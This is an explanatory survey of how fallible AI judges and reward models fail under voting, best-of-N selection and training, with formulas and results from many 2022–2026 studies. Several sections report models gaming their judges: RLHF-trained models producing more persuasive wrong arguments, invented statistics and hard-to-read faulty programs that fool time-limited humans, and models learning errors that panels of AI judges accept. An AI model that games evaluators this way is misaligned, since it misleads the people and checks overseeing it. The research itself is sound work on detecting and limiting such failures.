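Real judges are somewhere in between, and asking again can even make things worse. Iyengar derived the exact condition. Let T_k be the share of correct outputs that a majority of k verdicts accepts, and F_k the share of wrong ones, so that T_1 = τ and F_1 = f. The ceiling becomes

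pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k)

This depends on the verdicts only through the ratio of F_k to T_k. Asking k times therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when

F_k/F_1 > T_k/T_1

Voting hurts when it increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A majority vote makes the judge's more likely verdict on an output even more likely, so it tends to reject a falsehood that fools the judge 30% of the time and accept one that fools it 70% of the time.

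For example, suppose that 60% of wrong outputs each fool the judge 75% of the time, and the other 40% do so 5% of the time. A single verdict accepts 47% of all wrong outputs, but a large majority vote accepts 60%, because it accepts everything in the first group and nothing in the second. If the judge always accepts the same 90% of correct outputs, voting doesn't change that share, and at p = 0.4 the ceiling falls from 56% to 50%. The ceiling can also rise despite the extra false acceptances. If the judge instead accepted each correct output 60% of the time, a large vote would accept all of them, and the ceiling would rise from 46% to about 53%.

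Iyengar checked the condition on the pool of eight AI judges, picking one at random for each verdict. The judges assessed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's answers to MATH-500 and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Going from one verdict to nine | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | multiplied by 1.05 | multiplied by 0.75 |
| Correct answers accepted | multiplied by 1.03 | multiplied by 1.07 |
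| Average ceiling | 71.8% to 71.7% | 56.9% to 63.8% |
| Problems where the ceiling fell | 61% | at most 14% |

With 64 answers per question, the extra verdicts raised the success rate on GPQA by 4.8 percentage points. On MATH-500, they took nine times as much judging but changed the success rate by no more than 0.3 points in either direction, because many wrong answers convinced nearly every judge. A third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers convinced at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, about a sixth would have.

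Other experiments suggest that AI judges commonly make the same mistakes, even when different companies built them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority verdict of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The panel's vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

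Kohli summarized this with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that k correlated votes are worth:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which was 0.391. Nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 1/φ, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a somewhat better figure for another panel, whose ten judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. Those judges also shared errors, even when they differed in model family, prompt style or training.

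Writing more tests for a program can fail in the same way. In *Verification Trap* (2026), an AI wrote the tests used to choose among 64 candidate programs. When the task came with a false premise, increasing the number of tests from five to 30 barely changed how often they selected a wrong program when a correct one was available on one benchmark, and helped only modestly on another. The paper's explanation is that the false premise had contaminated the tests too.

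Changing what the judge looks for seems to help more. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one AI searches a solution for specific errors, from the overall argument down to the details, and another decides whether each reported error is real and serious. The system was built for problems where valid solutions are rare and human experts make the final check. Compared with repeated voting, it sent the experts 46% fewer invalid solutions while rejecting equally few valid ones. In the formula's terms, f fell by 46% and τ stayed the same, a gain of a little under one bit. That would raise a ceiling of 71% to about 82%, but a ceiling of 4.5% to only about 8%.

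## Keeping the output with the highest score

Reward models and many other judges give scores instead of verdicts, so a developer can draw N outputs and keep the one that scores highest, a method called best-of-N. As N grows, the winner comes from higher on the judge's scale. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?* that with 64 draws, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. A judge can therefore be accurate on ordinary outputs and still choose badly if its mistakes are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

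Iyengar proved a precise version of this. Let g_c(y) be how common the score y is among correct outputs, and g_w(y) how common it is among wrong ones. The fraction of outputs scoring y that are correct is

η(y) = p g_c(y) / (p g_c(y) + (1 − p) g_w(y))

This is the precision formula with g_c in place of τ and g_w in place of f. If η(y) approaches a limit at the top of the scale, then as N grows, the precision of best-of-N approaches that limit.

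That limit can be far higher than the ceiling for a pass-or-fail judge. The judge that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones had a ceiling of only 4.5% when one output in 1,000 was correct. Suppose this judge scores outputs and passes everything above a cutoff, and that the scores of correct and wrong outputs follow normal (bell-shaped) curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong outputs average 0, those acceptance rates imply a cutoff of about 2.05 and an average of about 3.7 for correct outputs.

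| Score | Outputs that score at least this | Correct share at this score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 470 | 7% |
| 4 | 1 in 2,400 | 74% |
| 5 | 1 in 10,300 | 99% |

The best of 10,000 outputs would be correct roughly 97% of the time. The judge is the same as before, but a pass-or-fail verdict discards how far above the cutoff an output scored, which is most of the information in this example.

The example depends on the two spreads being equal. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) show what happens with normal curves when wrong outputs have the more variable scores. The highest scores then belong to wrong outputs, even if wrong outputs score lower on average, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. If correct outputs have the higher average, accuracy rises first, and the wrong outputs catch up at roughly

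N* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

Here μ is the average score and σ the spread of scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) outputs. If correct outputs score one point higher on average, N* is about 7 when the wrong outputs' spread is half a point larger, and about 3,000 when it is a quarter of a point larger. If correct outputs score 3.7 points higher on average and the wrong outputs' spread is half a point larger, N* is nearly a trillion. The formula is only a rough guide, and it leaves out the share of outputs that are correct.

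Yano and colleagues propose estimating these quantities without knowing which outputs are correct, by sorting the scores into two clusters and treating the outputs in the higher one as correct. If the judge consistently scores some common falsehood above the correct outputs, this method will treat the falsehood as correct.

Keeping the top-scoring answer has worked on some real questions and failed on others. Iyengar tried it with Weaver, a score that combines many weak judges. On MATH-500, this method gave 86% to 93% accuracy with 4 to 64 samples, compared with about 81% when selecting by AI judges' verdicts. On GPQA, the method reached about 43%, worse than asking a single AI judge (46% to 49%).

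### True value plus error

Research proposals are better or worse by degrees, so it is more natural to give each one a true value, V, and treat its score as V plus an error, X. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa analysed this model in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) and applied it to the 10,000-bit alignment proposals from the 2022 dispute.

The simplest case has V and X independent and normally distributed. The expected true value of an output with a given score is then

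average V + (score − average score) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance, the square of the spread. If value and error have equal spread, half of any excess score is real. Let both have an average of 0 and a spread of 1, so the score has a spread of √2, or about 1.41. The best of 1,000 draws from a normal curve lies about 3.24 spreads above the average, so the winner scores about 4.6 and is truly worth about 2.3.

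Someone who could see true values would get 3.24 from the same 1,000 draws, and would need only about 55 draws to get 2.3. Choosing the best of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of selection, and the best of 55 about 5.8. Ten bits of selection for appearance therefore gave almost six bits of selection for truth, which is impossible according to the 2022 claim about the missing 100 bits. The ratio approaches one half as N grows, though, so 100 bits of selection for truth would take about 200 bits of selection for appearance. Nobody can draw 2^200 samples, so the claim is still right about what sampling can achieve in practice.

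Whether any of this holds depends mainly on how quickly large errors become rare. With a normal curve, fewer than 1% of the values that are at least four standard deviations above average are also at least five above. Very large errors are then so rare that a very high score most likely comes from a fairly large error together with a fairly large true value. If extreme errors are common enough, a very high score most likely comes from one enormous error and an ordinary true value.

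In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) give exact conditions for both outcomes. In each case V and X are independent, V has a finite average, and someone keeps only outputs that score above a threshold t, which then rises without limit.

- The expected true value rises without limit if V has no upper bound and Pr(X > t + 1) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0.
- The expected true value falls back to the average of V if Pr(X₁ + X₂ > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches 2 for two independent errors X₁ and X₂, and if t^q Pr(V > t) / Pr(X > t) approaches 0 for some q greater than 1.

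The ratio of 2 means that when the sum of two errors is huge, one error almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The last requirement is that large true values be much rarer than equally large errors.

The second outcome occurs, for example, when V is still normal with a spread of 1, but every error is at least 1 and exceeds any larger x with probability 1/x³. The errors have a slightly smaller spread (0.87) than the true values, so the judge seems fairly accurate on ordinary outputs. Yet the highest-scoring output of 1,000 has a true value of only about 0.4. The highest-scoring output of a million has a true value of about 0.04 and a score of around 100, nearly all of it error.

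Some errors lie between these two kinds, such as those that follow a Laplace curve. This curve has a sharper peak than the normal curve, and its tails shrink by the same factor with every extra unit. Gui and colleagues worked out what happens in each case when true value has an upper limit. Their result applies directly to outputs that are either right (V = 1) or wrong (V = 0).

| Independent error | How much a very high score multiplies the odds of being correct | Precision at the top if 5% of outputs are correct |
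|---|---|---|
| Normal | without limit | 100% |
| Laplace, scale 0.26 | about 47 | 71% |
| Heavy-tailed | 1 | 5% |

The precision of a judge with Laplace errors has the same kind of ceiling as that of a pass-or-fail judge, because beyond a certain point a higher score adds no further evidence that an output is correct. When a judge's errors are heavy-tailed, its top scores give no evidence of correctness, and its precision falls back to the share of all outputs that are correct.

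### Errors that depend on value

A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic" because the theorems only show that the chosen output is no better than an unselected one. The chosen output can be worse on average only if the errors are not independent.

Thomas and Kwa accept that independence fails in practice. They expect ambitious plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate. Dependence can also help, because some of the best outputs, such as formal proofs, are unusually easy to check. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* thought the independence assumption implausible because an expert may judge ordinary alignment proposals well, but if a proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation, the expert's rating no longer tracks its quality at all, and the error is nothing like random noise.

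Even an unbiased judge with normally distributed errors can fail. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, plans' true values have a spread of 1. The judge makes random errors with a spread of 2 on plans worth between −1 and 1, and scores all other plans exactly. Almost all very high scores then belong to the middling plans, so selecting harder for high scores mostly finds plans worth no more than 1.

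Gui and colleagues proved a general version for normally distributed errors. If scores vary most at one level of true value, the highest-scoring of a very large number of outputs will come from that level. When scores vary most among the worst outputs, this method therefore selects one of the worst. In their simulations of this case, best-of-N became worse than random choice by the time N reached 512. In one of the failing settings, the judge's rank accuracy, a standard measure of how well scores order outputs, was still 0.83.

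### A penalty for straying from the original model

Training penalties for drift usually measure it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the new model's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Best-of-N has a KL divergence of at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 5.9 nats for N = 1,000.

The hope is that a small drift can do only a small amount of damage. Kwa and colleagues proved that this fails when scores are heavy-tailed, because a model can reach any average score at all with as little drift as you like. Take scores that exceed x with probability 1/x³. Scores above a million then occur once in 10^18 outputs. A model that instead produces them once in 100,000 outputs raises its average score by at least 10. The drift is only about 0.0003 nats, because it equals roughly the new frequency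 times the logarithm of the increase:

10^−5 × ln(10^−5 / 10^−18) ≈ 0.0003

By comparison, taking the best of 1,000 in the normal example raised the average score by 4.6, with a penalty of 5.9 nats. In the heavy-tailed case, the average true value hardly changes, because 99,999 of every 100,000 outputs are the same as before. The penalty fails because the penalty for making an output more common grows only with the logarithm of its rarity, and under heavy tails the score grows faster than that logarithm.

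With light tails, a small drift allows only a small gain in score. If the errors are also independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. For the heavy-tailed case, Kwa and colleagues claim only that the penalty doesn't rule out the bad solutions, not that training must find them. Capping the reward does rule them out, but a cap can distort what the developer wants, as it would for a trading program whose largest gains and losses matter most.

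Best-of-N can't exploit heavy tails so easily, because it makes each output at most N times as likely as before. Raising an output's frequency from 10^−18 to 10^−5 would take at least 10^13 samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones, the best-of-N score can grow no faster than a power of log N. This limits how high the score can get, but it doesn't make the selected output any better.

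Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. The 7-billion model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses were close to normally distributed, but it was unclear whether its scores for random text had heavy tails. The researchers then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A chatbot that gave the best of these 1% of the time would drift by about 13 nats and raise its average score by less than 0.03, whereas the exploit would raise the score a lot with little drift.

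### The rise and fall of true score

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the first careful measurements of how true value changes under this kind of optimization. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true value. They used this model to label pairs of outputs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict the labels. They then optimized GPT-3 models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one.

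As optimization continued, the true score rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the true score with

- d(α − βd) for best-of-N
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), with a true score of α²/(4β). The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. That extension is smaller than it sounds, since it only raises d from about 2.4 to 3.2.

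Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so the true score peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. A 6-billion-parameter generator started with better outputs than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but its true score peaked after nearly the same amount of drift. Adding a KL penalty only had the same effect as stopping optimization early.

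The large reward model that stood in for the truth was also fallible. One prompt asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a tornado, which the large model scored much lower. The best of 30,000 was a pothole, which it scored slightly above the sponge.

Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they make true value rise steadily with the score. Gao and colleagues mainly attributed the fall to outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving them higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues likewise suspect that the errors depend on true value, though they acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

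### Newer reward models

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment, treating a 70-billion-parameter model's scores as the true scores. They trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and tested them on 128 prompts with 8,192 responses each. For every reward model they found the N that gave the highest true score, then examined how this peak depended on M, the number of comparisons in the training data.

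Their theory says that if true values are normal with spread σ, no method can gain more than

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2rM)})

where K is the KL divergence and r is the share of outputs in the data that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more optimization can't help, however many outputs the generator can produce. With 300,000 comparisons and r = 1, that happens at about 13 nats, or 19 bits. The peaks did grow roughly as the square root of log M, which explained 99% of the variation for the smallest reward model. Plain log M fitted almost equally well. Either way the returns are poor. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only 40%.

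This bound supports the pessimists, since it limits how much truth a judge with finite training can select for. But the theory assumes that comparing two outputs reveals nothing about any others. A judge who has learned a general rule, such as how to check a step of algebra, can apply it to outputs that nobody has compared, so the 19-bit limit doesn't apply to every judge.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) distorted rewards in different ranges and also found that errors among the best outputs did the most harm. Results looked acceptable after a little optimization but collapsed after more. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example of such an error, in which a reward model placed a long, step-by-step solution at the 99.8th percentile although the answer was wrong. A developer who drew 500 outputs would expect about one to score that high.

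Gui and colleagues studied how often this reverses the benefit of best-of-N. They point out that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. Stretching the scale can make scores look heavy-tailed without changing which output is chosen, so the shape of the raw scores can't show how often best-of-N fails. They therefore measured how often outputs at each rank were correct. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction-following and programming, they found few failures at the top, all of them in programming.

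They also had four reward models score 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics collections. When the reward models were given both question and answer, more samples never reliably lowered accuracy. When they were given only the answer, one model's accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at N = 4 and was six percentage points lower at N = 256. Hiding the question's text but keeping its place in the input largely removed this decline, so the unfamiliar format seems to have done more damage than the missing information.

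These results count against the view that the top of a judge's scale is mostly error, at least for current reward models on questions with definite answers. However, the 65 combinations had only 32 responses per prompt, and a fault confined to the top fraction δ of the scale has little effect until N reaches about 1/δ. Leike's best of 1,000,000 ideas would come from the top millionth of the judge's scale about 63% of the time. Testing that region directly would take about a million outputs of known quality for each question, and nobody has close to that many for alignment proposals.

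## Training a model against a fallible judge

Keeping the best of N outputs makes any one output at most N times as likely as before, so it rarely yields a convincing falsehood that the generator almost never writes. Training has no such limit because it changes the generator itself, and an output that once appeared in one attempt in a million can become the usual one. Some outputs are still more likely than others, but training the generator for the judge's acceptance can make convincing falsehoods more likely.

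Whether training makes errors more convincing depends partly on what the judge rewards. Training pushes up s, the share of outputs that the judge accepts. This equals τp + f(1 − p), where p is the share of outputs that are correct, and τ and f are the rates at which the judge accepts correct and incorrect outputs. If the other rates stay fixed, raising p by one percentage point adds τ − f of a point to s, and raising f by one point adds 1 − p of a point. With a good judge (τ = 0.95, f = 0.02) and a generator that is right half the time, a point of p adds 0.93 and a point of f adds 0.5. If f is 0.65 instead and the generator is right only a fifth of the time, a point of p adds 0.3 and a point of f adds 0.8, so making errors more convincing raises s more than making more answers correct. This calculation leaves out how easily a model can learn either change, which has to be measured by experiment.

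### Human evaluators with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether this kind of training makes models better at misleading people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They applied reinforcement learning from human feedback to two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests.

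Having people rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used rewards that approximated human ratings. For the reading questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one on chatbot users' general preferences. For the programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had written only 2.4 simple tests per program. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

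Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They had three minutes for each answer, with the passage in front of them, and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own test cases. Nobody told either group whether an output came from the model before or after training.

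| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After the model's training, the evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its outputs, while correctness barely changed. The figures for f cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in f doesn't come from a change in which questions it failed. In the first row, the evaluators were less accurate than a coin toss after the training. They weren't putting in less effort on programs, where they spent slightly longer than before (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

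Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often inconsistent or relied on irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and the statistics it invented were more persuasive. The incorrect programs it wrote also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, which those programs tended to pass. One program passed all of its evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easy to find.

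Wen and colleagues also trained models with an accurate reward, given only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test. Correctness improved, and f rose much less than under the imitation rewards. So the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seem to have caused most of the effect.

### Passages that the model never saw

In December 2025, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that they had failed to replicate one of the three set-ups, the reading questions with the general reward model. They found two problems in the original code. The reward model never received the passage, and the model in training received only the beginning of it. In 86% to 88% of cases, that beginning didn't contain enough information to settle the question.

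When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. The trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model, and made some smaller changes to the prompts. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, the model learned very little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but it can't fully explain why accuracy fell.

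According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team considered the limited information part of the design, because real evaluators also work with limited information. This is a fair defence of using a judge who can't read everything, but a weaker defence of hiding the passage from the model, because then p cannot rise and the model can earn more reward only by arguing better for a guess. The reading results still show what training does when the generator has no way to find the correct answer, but they are little evidence of what it does when the generator could be right.

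The programming result has held up better. The code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense programs, but most descriptions were left intact. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that set-up or repeat any of the human evaluations. They think the underlying risk is plausible but the reported effect is probably too large.

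*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related pattern. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's responses, an increase of 48%. On one benchmark, the same training increased the model's use of weasel words, empty rhetoric, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. These counts of misleading language don't measure how often an evaluator accepted a wrong answer.

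### A model that accepts its own answers

AI judges are cheap enough for researchers to run many such experiments on problems with known answers. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family solve school mathematics problems and then judge their own solutions without an answer key. Each model wrote four answers to each training question, and Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also checked the final numbers against the correct ones but kept the results out of the training.

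To keep accuracy low, Zhou made the model answer in a short fixed format with step-by-step reasoning switched off. After two rounds of training, the share of answers that the 4-billion-parameter model accepted rose from 0.72 to 0.94 on 1,319 test problems, while accuracy stayed near 0.20.

Of the two acceptance rates, τ stayed at about 0.96 while f rose from 0.65 to 0.91. Precision fell from 28% to 21%, so by the end the judge was hardly better than no judge. At the start, raising f by a point increased acceptance about 2.5 times as much as raising accuracy by a point, because 1 − p was 0.79 and τ − f was 0.31. By the end the ratio was more than 13, because the model gained less from being right as the judge accepted more of its errors.

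When Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the answers, f rose by nearly as much, so the rise came mostly from changes in the answers and not from the trained model, which was also the judge, becoming more lenient. The wrong answers that got through after training were shorter on average than the earlier ones and tidily laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic and no obvious trick.

Zhou also ran the same procedure with a reward for matching the correct answer exactly. The gap between acceptance and accuracy then moved by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by about 0.03. This shows that the inflation came from the judge's verdicts. The small rise in accuracy also suggests that so little training could not have taught the model much mathematics under any reward, which made it easy for a flawed judge to do damage in this setting.

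### A ceiling on the gap

The gap between acceptance and accuracy has a simple upper limit:

s − p = f(1 − p) − (1 − τ)p ≤ 1 − p

The first term is the share of outputs that are wrong and accepted, and the second is the share that are correct and rejected. The gap is largest when the judge accepts every output, in which case it equals the share of outputs that are wrong. If training leaves accuracy unchanged, a developer can calculate this maximum in advance.

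| Model and task | Accuracy before training | Limit on the gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning off | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| 8 billion parameters, reasoning off | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 4 billion parameters, reasoning on | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 4 billion parameters, factual questions | 0.89 | 0.11 | −0.04 |

The gap can be small even when the judge is easy to fool. With reasoning switched on, f was still 0.54 after training, so the judge accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Only about one accepted answer in ten was wrong, because the model gave few wrong answers. The same judge would do far worse on problems that the model usually fails, which include most open research problems.

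Starting with a low f helps only sometimes. When Zhou used Llama-3.1-8B as both model and judge, it accepted 13% of its own wrong answers at first, and training had a weaker effect. But the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model started lower than the 4-billion-parameter one, at 44%, and ended higher, at 93%.

### Other judges and panels

If each judge made different mistakes, answers from a model trained to fool one judge would often fail to fool another. Zhou gave the 4-billion-parameter model's wrong answers to judges that had not been used in its training.

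| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel of the three above, all must accept | 44% | 55% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |

If the three judges erred independently at these rates, all three would accept about 47% of the trained model's wrong answers. The panel accepted 55%, barely less than its Llama member did alone. That was the lowest figure from three training runs, which averaged 65%. AI judges share many errors even without training, as Kohli's panel of nine did, but training produced new ones. After training, all three judges accepted the model's wrong answers to 255 problems where they had not all accepted its answer before, including 117 where none of them had.

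Using the panel's verdict as the reward made matters worse. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. The share accepted by the 14-billion-parameter judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The model had apparently learned to satisfy three judges at once by making errors that almost any judge of this type would accept.

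Zhou explains this with a short theorem. It assumes that the judges agree on what looks plausible, that each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and that under the panel's voting rule an extra vote in favour never turns acceptance into rejection. Under these assumptions, making wrong answers look more plausible can never lower the panel's f, however many judges there are.

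The theorem assumes that judges share a single notion of plausibility, but real judges share one only partly. The trained answers raised the model's own f by 25 points but Llama's by only 9. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small AI judge learned to write overlong replies and repeat earlier turns, and these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger judge. A better judge can easily learn to discount padding. A wrong sum in a well-written solution is harder to catch, because the judge has to redo the sum.

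### Judges that answer first

Zhou first tried telling the judge to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if in doubt, but f on the trained model's wrong answers was still 0.719. Zhou then made the judge write down its own final answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and accept only if the two matched. This lowered f to 0.012, even though the judge could see the proposed answer the whole time. Hiding the proposed answer gave almost the same result.

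A judge that answers independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself, so

f ≤ 1 − (the judge's own accuracy)

The judge solved 93% of these problems, which gives a limit of 0.07. The measured 0.012 is below this limit because two independent mistakes rarely lead to the same number. The earlier figure of 0.719 is about ten times the limit, so the judge's supposedly independent working must have followed the answer it was shown.

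At an accuracy of 0.20, this change raises precision from about 21% to about 95%. A verdict then provides about 6.3 bits of selection toward truth, up from about 0.1. In three training runs that used the method as a reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, though the model's accuracy didn't improve.

Leike's plan relies on evaluation being easier than generation, but a judge that answers first doesn't use that advantage, since it has to solve the problem before it can judge the solution. In Zhou's experiment the judge could solve the problems easily, and the generator was weak only because Zhou had switched off its reasoning. The method also needs final answers that can be matched against the judge's, and research proposals don't have them.

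Having a judge answer a problem before it evaluates other answers can make its judgments worse if it can't solve the problem. Zhou had judges choose among 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems. Committing to its own solution first cut the gap between acceptance and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23 for a judge with 8 billion parameters. It raised the gap from 0.59 to 0.64 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

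Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, found the same with much stronger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight short programs in each of 12 rounds, building each round on the two best programs so far. Half of a program's score came from tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8, which judged the programs using the recommended settings of a widely used evaluation tool. The experiment used repeated selection and trained neither model. Gozel counted a program as convincing but wrong if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. The table gives the number of such programs out of 96 for each of two runs.

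| Task | Ordinary judging | Judge answers first | Times the judge solved the task in three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| Parsing durations | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 |

In the first task, the program had to merge intervals that touch or overlap. The winning program also merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4, which don't touch. The judge correctly described what the line responsible did and gave it as a reason for full marks.

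On the second task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed inputs and passed two thirds of the hidden checks. One run ended with programs that also passed exactly two thirds, while the evaluator's score was 0.99. Under ordinary judging, both runs had ended with fully correct programs.

The perfect result on intervals may be partly luck. The judge commits to one solution at the start of each run, and if it solves this task only one time in three, it would start both of two runs correctly only one time in nine. Three tries are too few to measure that rate well, but a developer using the method can afford many more. Gozel recommends such a check, which cost about 15 pence for this judge. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the interval task in all three tries, and under ordinary judging only four of 96 programs fooled it. A judge's skill at the particular task seems to matter more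 than its general strength, although the evidence is two small tasks. The generator solved the other two tasks at once, which left nothing to exploit.

Developers have not yet adopted the method. Gozel examined 24 default judge settings from eight evaluation frameworks, and none made the judge commit to an answer first. Nine included an instruction to work the problem out with the proposed answer in view, the version that left Zhou's f at 0.719.

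### Twelve pairs of model and judge

How far a model can fool its judge might depend on the judge's ability or on how much more able the judge is than the model. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two by training models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics against eight judges, in 12 model-judge pairs. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and answered only yes or no, with no reasoning. The reward was the judge's confidence in "yes", and Wang set each acceptance cutoff so that 80% of correct answers passed before training.

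These are the seven pairs with the smaller model, which answered 33% of the problems correctly before training. Rank accuracy is the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

| Judge | Rank accuracy | f before | f after | Model's accuracy after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 0.76 | 43% | 99% | 2% |
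| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.76 | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 0.83 | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.84 | 28% | 76% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.84 | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 0.89 | 16% | 47% | 33% |

Training tended to fool judges with higher rank accuracy less. Across all 12 pairs, the correlation between rank accuracy and the share of the possible rise in f that occurred was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. A judge's size alone was a poor predictor of that share. Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

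With the 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the counting argument's prediction nearly came true. The judge accepted all of the model's answers, and 98% of them were wrong. The resulting gap of 0.98 between acceptance rate and accuracy is well above the 0.67 calculated from the model's starting accuracy, so that calculation is reliable only if training doesn't make the model worse. Yet the same model kept its accuracy of 33% under the best judge, even though the problems had just as many possible wrong answers.

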